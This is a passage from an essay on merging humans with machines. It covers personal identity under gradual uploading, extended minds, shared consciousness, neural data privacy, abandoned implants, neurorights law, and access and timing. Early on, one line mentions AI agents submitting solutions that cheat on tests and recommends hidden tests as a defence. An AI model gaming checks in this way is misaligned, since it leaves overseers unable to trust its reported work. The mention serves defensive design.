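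Some results should still hold at any size. For example, averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares, whether the group has five people or eight billion. The world's network also looks more like the experiments with a dominant center than those with equal neighbors, since a few companies rank what most people read and hundreds of millions of people ask questions of the same few AI models. Everyone benefits when the center is right, but its errors reach nearly everyone at once and leave few people whose different mistakes could cancel them.

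The designs that look most promising all limit the connection in some way. For example, people write down their own guesses before seeing anyone else's, an AI tutor gives a hint without the answer, or a feed ranks contemptuous posts lower. Vaid recommends that a system run hidden tests before marking any work as accepted, so that other agents don't copy a solution that cheats.

The harmful designs give people an answer before they have thought about the question, or let one voice reach everyone unchecked. If answers popped up like memories, as Kurzweil wants, independent judgment would be very hard to protect, because people would have no time to make their own guess first.

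## Would the person survive the merger?

Even if connected people think better together, anyone deciding whether to join will want to know whether they will still be there afterwards. This raises three questions: whether the person who comes out is the same one who went in, whether that person is conscious at all, and whether each person keeps a separate mind or becomes part of a larger one. These questions can have different answers. An exact duplicate of someone could be conscious and still be a different person, while a patient under anesthetic remains the same person without being conscious.

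An imaginary example helps keep the questions separate. Mara signs up for a service that nobody can build today. Every month, it moves 1 percent of her memories to the network, and the originals fade. A device in her brain fetches each moved memory as quickly as her brain once did. After 100 months, a little over eight years, she can remember everything she could before, but her brain stores none of it.

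### What makes Mara the same person

Two people can be exactly alike without being the same person. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. Philosophers therefore look for a connection other than likeness that makes someone the same person over time, and they disagree about what that connection is.

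Biological theories say that a person survives if her brain or living body does. By that standard Mara survives, because her brain stays alive throughout, and she would survive even if the company lost all her files in month 101 and she woke up recognizing nobody. Many people would find that a poor sort of survival and may prefer a psychological theory, which requires continuity of memory, character and intention. Mara meets that standard too while the service works, but her survival now depends partly on a server. Losing the files would destroy much of what made her Mara, even though her brain would still hold her temperament and habits.

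In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined surgeons putting the two halves of a brain into separate bodies, where each half wakes up with the original person's memories and character. The two people can't both be the original, since they are not each other, yet neither lacks anything that a sole survivor would have had. Parfit concluded that people are wrong to worry about identity, and that what matters is psychological connection, which comes in degrees and can link one earlier person to two later ones.

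On Parfit's view, Mara should ask how much of her continues. Suppose the company also "tidies" 1 percent of her memories each month, picking them at random. Each month she is almost exactly like the Mara of the month before, but the share of her memories that nobody has touched after 100 months is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The chain from month to month is unbroken, but the direct connection to the woman who signed up has become much weaker. Something similar happens in ordinary life between the ages of ten and fifty, except that nobody else decides what the person forgets.

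*In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, by the philosophers Danaher and Petersen, discusses Christine Korsgaard's objection to Parfit. She argues that people are unified for a practical reason. A body can't walk in two directions at once, so its various drives have to lead to one plan. Mara has one body and must decide what to do with it today, wherever her memories are. Korsgaard accepts that technology could remove this practical need, so her argument supports Mara's unity as a person more strongly than that of someone whose brain shared control of several bodies.

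Philosophers have not settled the matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, which Chalmers cites, 34 percent favored a psychological theory of personal identity, 17 percent favored a biological one, and 12 percent thought identity was a further fact beyond both. Asked about a machine that destroys a traveler's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere, 38 percent leaned toward survival and 31 percent toward death. In a 2020 survey that asked about uploading itself, 54 percent leaned toward death and 27 percent toward survival.

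### Replacing a brain 1 percent at a time

Mara keeps her brain, but Dave, the subject of Chalmers's 2010 argument for gradual uploading, does not. Every month, surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that responds to every signal exactly as the old tissue did. Chalmers reasons as follows:

1. Replacing 1 percent of the brain in this way never turns Dave into somebody else.
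2. If no single replacement does so, the all-silicon Dave of month 100 is still Dave.
3. So Dave survives.

Anyone who rejects the first premise has to say which replacement kills the person. Chalmers can then make the replaced pieces smaller until his opponent has to claim that replacing one neuron can kill someone.

A better reply is that survival comes in degrees, as baldness does. A man can go bald without the loss of any single hair making him bald, and Dave might die gradually without dying in any particular month. Chalmers answers that brains replace their own matter over the years, and nobody thinks this is slowly killing everyone. That is a strong answer, though ordinary replacement uses the same kind of matter and leaves most neurons in place for life.

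Chalmers then speeds up the replacement. If Dave survives it over years, he should also survive it over hours, minutes or seconds, and it is hard to see why an instant scan that destroys the brain would be different. But Chalmers also gives an argument for the opposite conclusion. Suppose a scan leaves the original alive. The biological Dave keeps his house and friends, and the digital one seems to be a copy. If the digital one isn't Dave while the original lives, it seems unlikely that killing the original would make the digital one Dave.

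The two arguments can't both be sound. Chalmers leans toward optimism but says he would hesitate before a destructive scan. He thinks a pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages preserve identity, as they seem to when a ship's owner replaces one plank at a time. Building an identical ship from new planks, by contrast, makes a second ship.

Chalmers uses the same gradual process to argue that Dave stays conscious. Dave's experience could vanish suddenly, fade slowly or continue. If it vanished suddenly, it would have to depend on one tiny component. If it faded, Dave might see only in black and white by month 50 while sincerely describing an orange sunset, because the circuits keep his behavior unchanged. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that anyone could be so wrong about their own experience, so he concludes that it continues.

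All this assumes that circuits can duplicate what brain tissue does, as Chalmers acknowledges. The argument also fits uploading much better than merging. Kurzweil wants the new parts of the brain to have thoughts the old parts could not, so an enhanced person's behavior would change by design, and no one could look to unchanged behavior for reassurance. Chalmers thinks a person could also survive enhancement if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable continuity at every stage. Mara's tidied memories meet that condition every month, but she still loses most of them in their original form.

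### Schneider's doubts

According to the Library of Congress (2025), Susan Schneider's *Artificial You* (2019) opens with a shop in 2045 called the Center for Mind Design. Customers can buy "Human Calculator" for mathematics, "Zen Garden" for meditation, or "Hive Mind" to experience the thoughts of people they love. Schneider asks how many upgrades customers could buy before they stopped being themselves.

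Her main target is "patternism", the theory that a person is the pattern of brain connections behind their memories, personality and attitudes. *Artificial You*, a review of the book in The Philosophers' Magazine, attributes this view to many enthusiasts for merging. The theory appeals to people who hope to upload because a pattern can move to a computer. But a computer can also run the same pattern twice, and both copies would have an equal claim to be Dave.

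In Nautilus, Schneider connects patternism with the idea that the mind is software. Software is abstract, like a novel that can be printed in many copies, while a person seems more like one particular copy, which can be destroyed. Patternists could add that the pattern must continue through space and time without a jump, but then they would have to give up uploading by scan. Parfit could accept both copies of Dave and stop asking which one is him. Schneider's objection therefore works well against patternism as a theory of identity, but not against Parfit's view that identity doesn't matter.

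She has a similar worry about implants. In an op-ed that the New York Beacon reposted, she points out that radical changes to memory or personality could break psychological continuity, and that replacing parts of the brain with AI threatens survival on the brain-based view. She told TNW (2019) that AI could supplement the brain, but that replacing normal tissue might at some point end a person's life. Mara's case shows how a supplement can become a replacement. Her device supplements her memory in the first month and has replaced it by the last, although it does the same job throughout.

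Schneider also doubts that silicon can support consciousness. If it can't, putting chips in the parts of the brain responsible for experience would cause some loss of consciousness. Schneider notes that lab-grown brain tissue would avoid this problem, but it couldn't supply a wireless internet connection. Mara may be safer than Dave here because stored memories are mostly unconscious until she recalls them, and she still uses her own brain tissue to do that.

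Schneider told Horgan, in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, that her book proposes two tests for machine consciousness. In one, a chip temporarily takes over from a part of a person's brain that supports experience, and the person reports whether anything is missing. A report that half the room had disappeared would be good evidence against the chip, but a report of no change would prove less, because a perfect functional duplicate would produce the same report even if the experience had faded. Chalmers trusts such reports because he finds it implausible that someone could be so wrong about their own experience. Anyone who doesn't trust them has no obvious alternative test.

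People might also stop being conscious if they replace parts of their brains with programs that feel nothing. Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature*, repeats a scenario from Nick Bostrom in which people buy arithmetic, then language, then decisions about their own lives from such programs, and remove the brain parts they no longer need. Sotala compares them to viral RNA that shrank from 4,500 units to 220 over 74 generations when the biologist Sol Spiegelman supplied it with everything it needed to copy itself. Using a calculator doesn't make anyone less conscious, so the danger in Bostrom's scenario comes from removing brain parts, which is a separate decision from using the programs.

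### Is the network already part of Mara's mind?

Perhaps Mara's memories never left her mind. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything down in a notebook. To visit a museum, he looks up the address there, while a woman called Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto knew the address before he looked, just as Inga did, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They counted it as part of his mind because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it without checking.

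Critics reply that a notebook's contents reach Otto through his eyes and are never integrated with his thinking the way real memories are. In her 2024 lecture paper, Schneider shares this doubt about laptops but finds the case for implants much more convincing. She takes up Clark's example of Diva, who loses the ability to do division through brain damage and regains it with a chip. If the chip is part of Diva's mind, it is hard to see why moving it outside her skull and connecting it by radio would change that. Mara's service is more like Diva's chip than Otto's notebook.

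Clark applied the idea to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), arguing that people have always built thinking systems out of brains and tools, and that they now need to learn when to trust the new tools. But AI fits the original conditions badly. Otto wrote his notebook himself and can read all of it, while a chatbot composes a new answer each time and may get it wrong. Schneider adds that connected people may not even know how many networks they are part of.

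The extended mind thesis makes moving memories to a network look less like losing them. It is much less reassuring about consciousness, because many of its supporters claim only that thinking, not experience, extends beyond the head. It also makes a network failure more serious, because if the files are part of Mara's mind, deleting them is more like injuring her brain than damaging her property.

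### Two people with a bridge between their brains

Tatiana and Krista Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, are joined at the head. A band of neural tissue connects their brains at the thalamus, which relays signals from most of the senses. *A Case of Shared Consciousness* (Cochrane, 2020) collects observers' reports about them. With her own eyes covered, Tatiana can describe what Krista's eyes see. Krista, who doesn't like ketchup, can taste it when Tatiana eats it. Each can move some of the other's limbs, and they say they talk to each other in their heads.

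They are still two people. They have different tastes, they sometimes fight, and one can sleep while the other is awake. After a sledding accident in which Tatiana landed hard, Krista said she had felt it but that it hadn't hurt her.

When both twins feel a pain in Krista's arm, they might share one experience, or each might have her own. Cochrane admits that no practical test could settle this, since the twins would report the same thing either way. He thinks they probably do share some experiences. The brain seems to have no central place where it assembles an experience, so he argues that each part of an experience is located where the brain processes it. Krista's brain partly processes the pain before the signal reaches Tatiana's. But other theorists think that pain becomes conscious only through wider brain activity, which the twins may not share. Cochrane replies that this activity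 could make an experience conscious without changing its location, which is possible but hard to check.

The evidence comes from newspapers and television documentaries, not from a published scientific examination of the twins. Cochrane suggests asking them to agree silently on a number between one and a thousand and then say it aloud together. Repeated success would be hard to explain without some private channel.

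The twins are the best evidence that people can share sensations without becoming one person. They are weaker evidence about adults with implants, because the twins' brains grew around the bridge from before birth, and weaker still about a link with enough bandwidth to carry most of a brain's activity.

### Parts of a larger mind

Luke Roelofs, in *Combining Minds* (2019), argues that one conscious being can be made up of others, and that counting personalities doesn't settle how many unified streams of experience there are. His argument removes an objection in principle to joined minds, but it doesn't show that any particular cable would join them. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, go further and argue that the number of conscious subjects need not be a whole number. If they are right, Mara and her husband could link their brains a little more each month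 without two people becoming one in any particular month.

Danaher and Petersen think people should be open to forming a "hivemind". In their broad sense of the word, the members form a further agent that matters morally, much as a close couple or a company does. In the narrow sense, the members dissolve into the group and can't be recovered as separate people. Members can share goals and reasoning, or experiences, to varying degrees. Danaher and Petersen argue that closer union could bring more intimacy, solve harder problems, reduce selfishness and give people a larger purpose.

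Most of these benefits seem available in the broad kind of hivemind. The case for dissolving completely is weaker. Danaher and Petersen suggest that joining a collective could extend a person's life, since companies outlive their founders. Yet when they discuss consent, they compare complete dissolution to euthanasia, because the self would die. A company's survival does not keep its founder alive, though Parfit could say that some of what mattered to the founder continues in a good company.

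A larger mind might also exist already. *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (Schwitzgebel, 2014) takes materialism to mean that consciousness comes from the way matter is organized. Schwitzgebel imagines aliens that look like woolly mammoths and discuss Shakespeare, but have ten million insects in their heads and humps instead of neurons. Refusing to call them conscious looks like prejudice, so a conscious being can have living creatures as its parts, with gaps between them. The United States has some 300 million people who exchange vast amounts of information, and the country pursues goals, monitors itself and negotiates with others. Schwitzgebel thinks it does this at least as cleverly as a rabbit, and most materialists think rabbits are conscious.

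Chalmers suggested to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing the idea, that a country's clever behavior comes mostly from its clever citizens, not from the connections between them. This seems right about a treaty, which a few diplomats can write. Schwitzgebel replies that specialized parts of the brain also do most of its processing and then pass on the results. In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, Kammerer (2015) proposes a principle that would rule out consciousness in the country. Schwitzgebel objects in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the principle seems ad hoc. He is also unsure whether his own argument shows that the country is conscious or only that materialists have not yet explained what consciousness requires.

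If Schwitzgebel is right, Americans are already parts of a conscious whole and still have minds of their own, so belonging to a larger mind would be no threat in itself. But the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi holds that when one system sits inside another, only the level that integrates the most information is conscious. On his theory, if a network ever integrated more information than its members' brains did, all of them would lose consciousness at once, though they might go on talking as if nothing had happened. Schwitzgebel points out that one extra ballot in a sufficiently complicated election could have the same effect, which he takes as a reason to doubt the theory. It is a reason for doubt, but a strange implication doesn't refute Tononi's theory, just as the strangeness of a conscious United States doesn't refute Schwitzgebel's view.

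### Which steps Mara could take back

With so much disagreement, it makes sense for Mara to look at what she could undo.

| Step | Could she go back? | What she would need to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Copying memories while her brain keeps the originals | Yes, by disconnecting | Who can read or change the copies |
| Letting the originals fade | Only if engineers learn to write memories back | What she could still remember and do offline |
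| Adding a chip that supplements her brain | Often, though her brain may have adapted to it | How well she would function after its removal |
| Sharing sensations with another person | Yes, apart from what she had learned or felt | Whether she could tell her own wishes from the other person's |
| Replacing tissue that supports experience | No, if surgeons destroy the tissue | Whether the new part supports experience as well as behavior |
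| A scan that destroys her brain | No | Whether the copy would be her, and whether that matters to her |
| Dissolving into a group mind | No, because nobody separate would remain to leave | Whether anything she cares about would continue |

Danaher and Petersen sensibly advise people to try moderate forms of union before any irreversible step. A trial works only if the person can return and judge it. Mara could spend one day a month offline. In month 10, her day offline would leave her without a tenth of her memories, which would be a nuisance. In month 60, it would leave her without more than half, and she might not remember why she had wanted to be able to leave.

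If Chalmers is right, gradual change is therefore the safest way to survive, but it makes the point of no return easy to miss. Mara should choose her stopping point before she starts, while she still has all her memories to judge with. Better still, she could insist that her brain keep the original memories, which would avoid most of the problem.

Mara can find out by experiment how well she manages offline, but not whether she would survive a destructive scan. The copy would remember signing the form and sincerely report that the procedure had worked, whether or not Mara had lived through it.

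## Who would own the connection, and who could refuse it?

A person who moved her memories to a company's network might survive the change and still lose control of her life, because the company could read her memories, raise its prices or go bankrupt. People have already lost their implants when a company failed, and a court has ordered a company to delete a customer's brain data.

### What a decoder can pick up

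Mental privacy is a person's control over who can read or infer what is in their mind. Implants that turn attempted speech into text might also pick up words the user only thinks.

Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied imagined speech in four people with electrodes in the motor cortex, whom ALS or a stroke had left with little or no intelligible speech. When they imagined saying a word, their brain activity was much like the activity when they tried to say it, only weaker. Three of them then imagined saying sentences shown on a screen while a decoder converted their brain activity into words in real time. The decoder got 14 to 33 percent of the words wrong with a vocabulary of 50 words, and 26 to 54 percent wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, which two of them tried.

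Those participants wanted the decoder to succeed. The researchers also set tasks without mentioning inner speech, to study thoughts that people had not agreed to share. Two participants counted colored shapes, and the decoder's numbers tended to rise as they counted. One woman memorized rows of three arrows, and activity in her speech area showed which arrows she had seen, apparently because she was silently repeating something like "up, right, up". When participants thought freely, for example about a favorite movie quote, the output was mostly gibberish. The implants could pick up fragments of private verbal thought but not whole sentences, and much of what people think may not be in words.

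Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. They trained one decoder to treat inner speech as silence, which is possible because attempted speech produces an extra signal that imagined speech lacks. It worked well, though only on recordings. For implants meant to decode inner speech, they added a password. The user switches the decoder on by thinking "chitty chitty bang bang". In live tests with one participant, the system was 98.75 percent accurate at detecting whether she had thought the password.

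These safeguards protect users from accidents, but much less from whoever runs the software, who could train the decoder differently or ignore the password without the user noticing.

Equipment outside the skull reveals less. In 2023 Jerry Tang and colleagues used a brain scanner to reconstruct the gist of stories that people heard or imagined. But each person first had to spend about 16 hours in the scanner, and could defeat the decoder by thinking about something else. Cheap headsets can still reveal some information. In 2012 Ivan Martinovic and colleagues showed pictures and numbers to people wearing a consumer headset from Emotiv. The brain reacts differently to familiar things, and these reactions reduced the uncertainty about facts such as the wearer's bank by roughly 15 to 40 percent compared with guessing.

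Companies often don't need a headset to infer private traits. In 2013 Michal Kosinski and colleagues analyzed the Facebook "likes" of 58,000 volunteers. Given one gay man and one straight man, their model could tell which was which 88 percent of the time. For a Democrat and a Republican, the figure was 85 percent. Some of the volunteers had presumably never told anyone what the model inferred about them.

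### When the company leaves

Second Sight's Argus II implant used electrodes on the retina to let some blind people see patches of light and dark. According to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*, more than 350 people had one when the company began phasing it out in 2019, and the company then nearly collapsed. Science Friday describes a woman who was about to go down some stairs when she heard a beep and lost her sight because the system had powered down. Terry Byland, who had helped test the company's implants and had one in each eye, learned secondhand in 2020 that the company had abandoned the technology.

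In *Your eyes will be discontinued*, Sandberg compares this to the "bricking" of smart gadgets, which stop working when the maker stops supporting them. A bricked eye implant is harder to get rid of than a bricked speaker because removing it takes surgery.

Rita Leggett lost a working brain implant in 2013 because its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money. She had had epilepsy since birth when surgeons in Melbourne gave her the experimental device in 2010. It warned her about fifteen minutes before a seizure, which gave her time to take medication, and she stopped having seizures. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, a New Yorker article, quotes her saying of the device, "We became one." MIT Technology Review later reported that she and her husband had wanted to remortgage their house to buy it. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), based on interviews with one participant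 over six years, reports lasting trauma after the removal.

The doctors' reason was that the company would no longer be there to help if the battery died, a wire broke or the wound became infected. But the trial provided no counseling afterwards, and two years passed before anyone asked Leggett how she felt about the loss.

Hannah Galvin, another participant, hated her device. It correctly warned her of as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day. She became depressed, and was very relieved when surgeons removed it. A rule making all participants keep the implant, or all give it back, would have hurt either Galvin or Leggett.

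Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, ask whether a company can own an implant that works as part of someone's body. They argue that since the abolition of slavery, the law has held that nobody can own another person's body or its parts. They want companies to know this early because it would disrupt plans for monthly brain subscriptions. On this principle, a company could not switch off an implant if its user missed a payment.

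Owning the device would not have been enough for Leggett. She also needed batteries, spare parts, engineers and a company she could contact for help, and a right to be left alone does not oblige anyone to provide these.

### Consent that lasts

A patient normally signs a consent form before an implant operation. *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) argues that this consent is enough for putting the implant in but not for taking it out years later, because nobody knows in advance what living with one will be like. It quotes a user who stopped saying "I move the robotic arm" and started saying "I moved my arm."

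Zhao and Lin recommend asking users again at intervals, and having ethics committees keep reviewing a trial while people still have its implants. They also want people to be able to leave a study and keep the implant, with support. The need is becoming practical because China approved an implant for routine clinical use in March 2026. Hubei province has set a price of 3,139 yuan for removing implants, but Zhao and Lin found no matching provision for keeping them.

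One objection is that Leggett agreed to the removal when she joined the trial. Zhao and Lin reply that doctors don't usually hold competent patients to old instructions once they have changed their minds. This is a good reason not to remove an implant by force, but it doesn't settle who pays to maintain it. If every company had to support its trial devices forever, some would never start a trial, and Leggett might never have had her three good years. A company could set the money aside before the first operation, as mining companies in many places must do to cover the cleanup of a mine.

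Taken together, these cases suggest that consent to a lasting connection should cover at least:

- which signals leave the body, what the company may infer from them, and who else gets the results
- who can change the software, with fresh consent whenever an update makes the device do something new
- who will maintain the device if the company fails, and with what money and technical documents
- how the user can leave, keep or remove the device, and delete the data
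- when somebody independent will ask the user again

Data may be the most neglected issue. The systematic review *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* found no studies of the legal questions about data that arise when surgeons remove a device.

Asking people for consent again also protects them less as they become more dependent. Once most of her memories were on the server, Mara would agree to almost any new terms, so her first contract has to limit what the company can change later.

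### What the law protects

By late 2026, several laws and proposals addressed neural data, meaning information from measurements of the nervous system. They differed most in how they treated a company's inferences about people's minds from ordinary online behavior.

| Text | What it protects | What it leaves open | Conclusions from online behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2025 | Free choice, privacy, fair access | Enforcement, because it isn't binding | Covered when companies use the data to infer mental states |
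| Chile's constitution, amended 2021 | Brain activity and information derived from it | The detailed rules | Not clearly covered |
| Colorado privacy law, amended 2024 | Companies need consent to use neural data | Neural data that nobody uses for identification | Consent needed for some, such as those about health or sexual orientation |
| California privacy law, amended 2024 | People can limit some uses of neural data | Collection, unless the person acts | Not neural data, but still personal information |
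| US MIND Act, proposed 2025 | Nothing yet | Whether Congress passes it | Included in the study it would order |

The broadest text is the Recommendation from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. It covers eye movements and heart rate as well as brain signals, if someone uses them to infer a mental state. Workers should be able to opt in freely and opt out at any time, and employers should not use such data outside working hours. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, states should also restrict the use of neural data for "nudging" and prohibit even indirect pressure on people to enhance themselves. But the Recommendation is only guidance (UN News, 2025), and the United States, home of Neuralink and Merge Labs, is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

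Of the group, only Chile has a court ruling. Guido Girardi, who had promoted the constitutional amendment as a senator, bought an Emotiv headset and used it with a free account. The company stored his recordings, but he could not export them without paying. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to erase them. Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino call the ruling a landmark in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity* (2024). Emotiv told Context that it would delete the data, and it halted sales in Chile.

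The ruling helped Girardi, but other Chileans still lack detailed rules. The bill that would define neural data and set limits for companies has stalled, according to *Chile’s 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment*, a paper from September 2026. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* notes that Chile's health authority decided in 2024 that the headset was not a medical device. It remains unclear what a company may do with conclusions it draws from brain signals collected outside medicine.

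California's definition of neural data excludes anything "inferred from nonneural information". A headset recording that shows someone is bored is neural data, but the same conclusion drawn by a website from how fast the person scrolls is not. The website's conclusion may still count as personal information, which the person can ask to see, because the state's general privacy law covers profiles of psychological trends. Colorado's rules go further by requiring consent before a company infers a person's mental health from ordinary data, but they don't require it before the company infers that the person is bored or easy to persuade.

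Connecticut and Montana also have laws on neural data, as Alston & Bird's *Unlocking the MIND Act* points out, but there is no federal law. The proposed *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025* (MIND Act) would give the Federal Trade Commission a year and $10 million to study the subject. The commission would have to consider which uses to ban even when people consent, what happens to the data when a company goes bankrupt, and how to support implant users after a trial ends. The bill's only direct limits would apply to federal agencies, and they would come later. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025*.

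Advocates disagree about whether people need new rights for the brain. The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, who helped draft Chile's amendment, thinks they do, and in *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights* (Spichak, 2025) he calls some of the criticism "poorly informed". Bublitz thinks the rights to privacy, bodily integrity and freedom of thought already cover the main threats. The dispute is partly about wording, but Leggett's case suggests that money and enforcement matter more, since a right to keep her implant would have been little use without a company to maintain it.

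Drawing the line at the nervous system has practical advantages. An inspector can more easily tell whether a company sells a headset than which of a thousand clicks it used to guess someone's mood. A ban on every inference about mental states would also apply to a teacher who notices that a pupil is bored. Lawmakers could instead regulate uses, for example by forbidding employers to reject applicants over a predicted mental illness, whether the prediction came from a brain scan or a shopping history. Without such rules, laws on neural data will hardly affect Heylighen's global brain, which learns from clicks.

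### Expensive and bad, then cheap and good

Sarosiek and others fear that only the rich will get enhancements. Kurzweil replies that new technology is expensive and works badly at first, so the rich buy the flawed early version, and that almost everyone can afford it by the time it works well.

Mobile phones fit this description well. Motorola's first one cost $3,995 in 1983, about $13,000 in today's money, and ran for half an hour between charges. In 2025 about 82 percent of people aged ten and over owned a mobile phone, according to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications.

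Internet access fits less well. The ITU's *Facts and Figures 2025* estimated that six billion people, about three-quarters of humanity, were online. But the share was 94 percent in high-income countries and 23 percent in low-income ones, more than thirty years after the web opened to the public. Connection quality was even less equal, with 5G networks reaching 84 percent of people in rich countries and 4 percent in the poorest.

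AI has spread faster than either, partly because many people already had phones and companies offered free versions. But Microsoft estimated that about 25 percent of working-age people in the richer "Global North" used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14 percent in the rest of the world, and that the gap had widened during the year.

So Kurzweil is right about the direction, but the last few billion people may have to wait decades. The wait matters more when the technology helps those who have it get ahead. Suppose two people have equal savings, and one gets an implant that raises the annual return on their savings from 5 to 15 percent. Ten years later, the other gets the same implant free. By then the first person has about two and a half times as much money, and having the same implant will not close the gap.

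Implants may not get cheaper the way phones did either. The United States approved the first cochlear implant in 1984, and the device and surgery still cost tens of thousands of dollars there. By common estimates, only about one in twenty people worldwide who could benefit has one. Electronics get cheaper when factories make more of them, but an operation still takes a surgeon's time. If they can be built, Kurzweil's nanobots would avoid surgery.

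### When everyone else has one

Even if Kurzweil is completely right and the implant soon costs nothing, some people would not want it. Whether they could refuse would depend on what other people do.

Imagine 100 equally able people competing for ten jobs, each worth $50,000 more than the alternative. An implant is free, and anyone who has one beats anyone who doesn't, but it lets a company read the user's mind. Each person would pay $4,000 to keep their mind private. The first person to get the implant goes from a one-in-ten chance of a job to a certain job, a gain worth $45,000. The last goes from no chance to one in ten, a gain worth $5,000. That is more than $4,000, so everyone gets the implant. They then have the same chance as before, and each has given up privacy they valued at $4,000.

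If the implant costs $10,000, only about 35 people get it, because beyond that number the chance of getting one of the ten jobs isn't worth the price and the loss of privacy. The other 65 have no chance of a job. In this example, a lower price would reduce the inequality but increase the pressure to get the implant, so Kurzweil's reply solves one problem by making the other worse.

The example leaves out anything the implants might help people make or discover. A better surgeon saves more patients as well as winning jobs over other surgeons. Literacy also began as an advantage for a few and became nearly compulsory, and hardly anyone regrets it. Enhancements that mainly help some people outcompete others are therefore more worrying than those that help everyone. But literacy is an imperfect comparison, because a company might be able to read a person's thoughts through an implant or switch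 it off.

Bublitz and colleagues compare the pressure to get an implant to doping in sports, where athletes may risk their health because their rivals do. Bublitz's group wants a ban on selling non-medical implants until researchers can reliably test the effects on users' minds. Healthy people would lose little at first, since they have no compelling use for an implant yet. But such a test could take years to develop, and one country's ban would not stop people in another from getting ahead.

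Law can stop some kinds of pressure. Several American states already forbid employers from requiring workers to have microchips implanted, and a 2008 federal law bars employers from using genetic information in hiring. The genetic law works partly because employers can't see workers' genes, but they can see who finishes first and will promote the faster worker without asking about implants.

Refusing would be harder still if ordinary services required a connection. During the pandemic, many people in China needed a health code, usually on a smartphone, to board a train or enter a shop. Nobody had to buy a phone, but life without one became very difficult. *Cognitive frontiers*, a paper on neurotechnology and internet governance, includes "fair access to mental augmentation" among the new rights advocates have proposed. People who refuse an implant would need a different protection, such as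 a guarantee that they can still bank, vote, study and see a doctor.

Most Americans say they would refuse a brain implant meant to enhance their thinking. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey of about 10,000 adults, 78 percent did not want a chip in their brain to process information faster and more accurately, while 20 percent did. Only 13 percent thought widespread use would be good for society. Medical uses were much more popular, and 77 percent favored letting paralyzed people use such implants to move. In 2016, 32 percent had wanted an implant when Pew asked a similar but not identical question, so the surveys show no sign of growing enthusiasm. Both surveys came before Neuralink's first patient, and people may feel differently once others around them have implants.

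In a 2021 Pew survey, about six in ten people expected most people to feel pressure to get a chip if chips became common. A similar share said they would find chips more acceptable if users could turn the effects on and off. But an off switch might not be much help to someone competing with colleagues who leave their chips on all day.

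## Must the human problems be solved first?

Laws on mental privacy, money to maintain abandoned implants and protection for people who refuse a connection would all take years to arrange. Putting them in place before people merge with machines would therefore delay the merger, and delays can hurt people too. Whether Wood and Danaylov are right about the order depends on what people would lose by waiting, what they would do with the time, and whether anyone could make everyone else wait.

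### What waiting costs

Nick Bostrom has written about delay for more than twenty years, and his arguments can favor either hurrying or waiting. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003) he estimated how many people could live if humanity spread to other galaxies, and how many of those lives each second of delay prevents. Although that number is enormous, reducing the risk of extinction matters more than hurrying, because extinction would prevent all of those lives and a delay only a small share of them. If civilization could last a billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years, or 1 percent of that time.

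This argument works only if the future is very long. According to *Summary: High Risk, Low Reward*, surviving this century is less valuable if later centuries are dangerous too. If humanity faces a 10 percent chance of extinction every century, it will last about ten centuries on average, and lowering this century's risk by one percentage point adds only about ten years. Bostrom's figure of ten million years therefore depends on people eventually making extinction very unlikely.

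In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 620 million in ten years. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Building it at once would then raise life expectancy even if it had almost a 97 percent chance of killing everyone, because 3 percent of 1,400 years is 42 years, which is more than 40.

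Few people would take that bet, and Bostrom notes that most would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. In the more careful models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best delay usually ranges from a few months to several years. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still considers the paper an argument for rushing and finds that position "abhorrent". In a reply under the paper's LessWrong version, Bostrom said that counting only existing people is not the view he would endorse all things considered, though he thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view.

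The daily deaths are a better reason to hurry medicine than to hurry merging. A cancer patient needs a drug that works, whether or not the researchers who found it had implants. People who can't speak or move lose something with every year they wait for a brain implant, but companies are already testing those devices. Kurzweil would reply that nanobots are themselves the medicine, but nanobots could repair arteries without connecting anyone's neocortex to the cloud.

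Technology might also help solve the human problems. Bostrom expects that a superintelligence with good aims could advise governments on the consequences of large decisions and help them avoid war. DeepMind's AI mediator, which helped small groups in Britain move closer to agreement, is modest evidence for this. But governments often ignore good advice, and the owners of a superintelligence would ask it how to achieve peace only if they already wanted peace.

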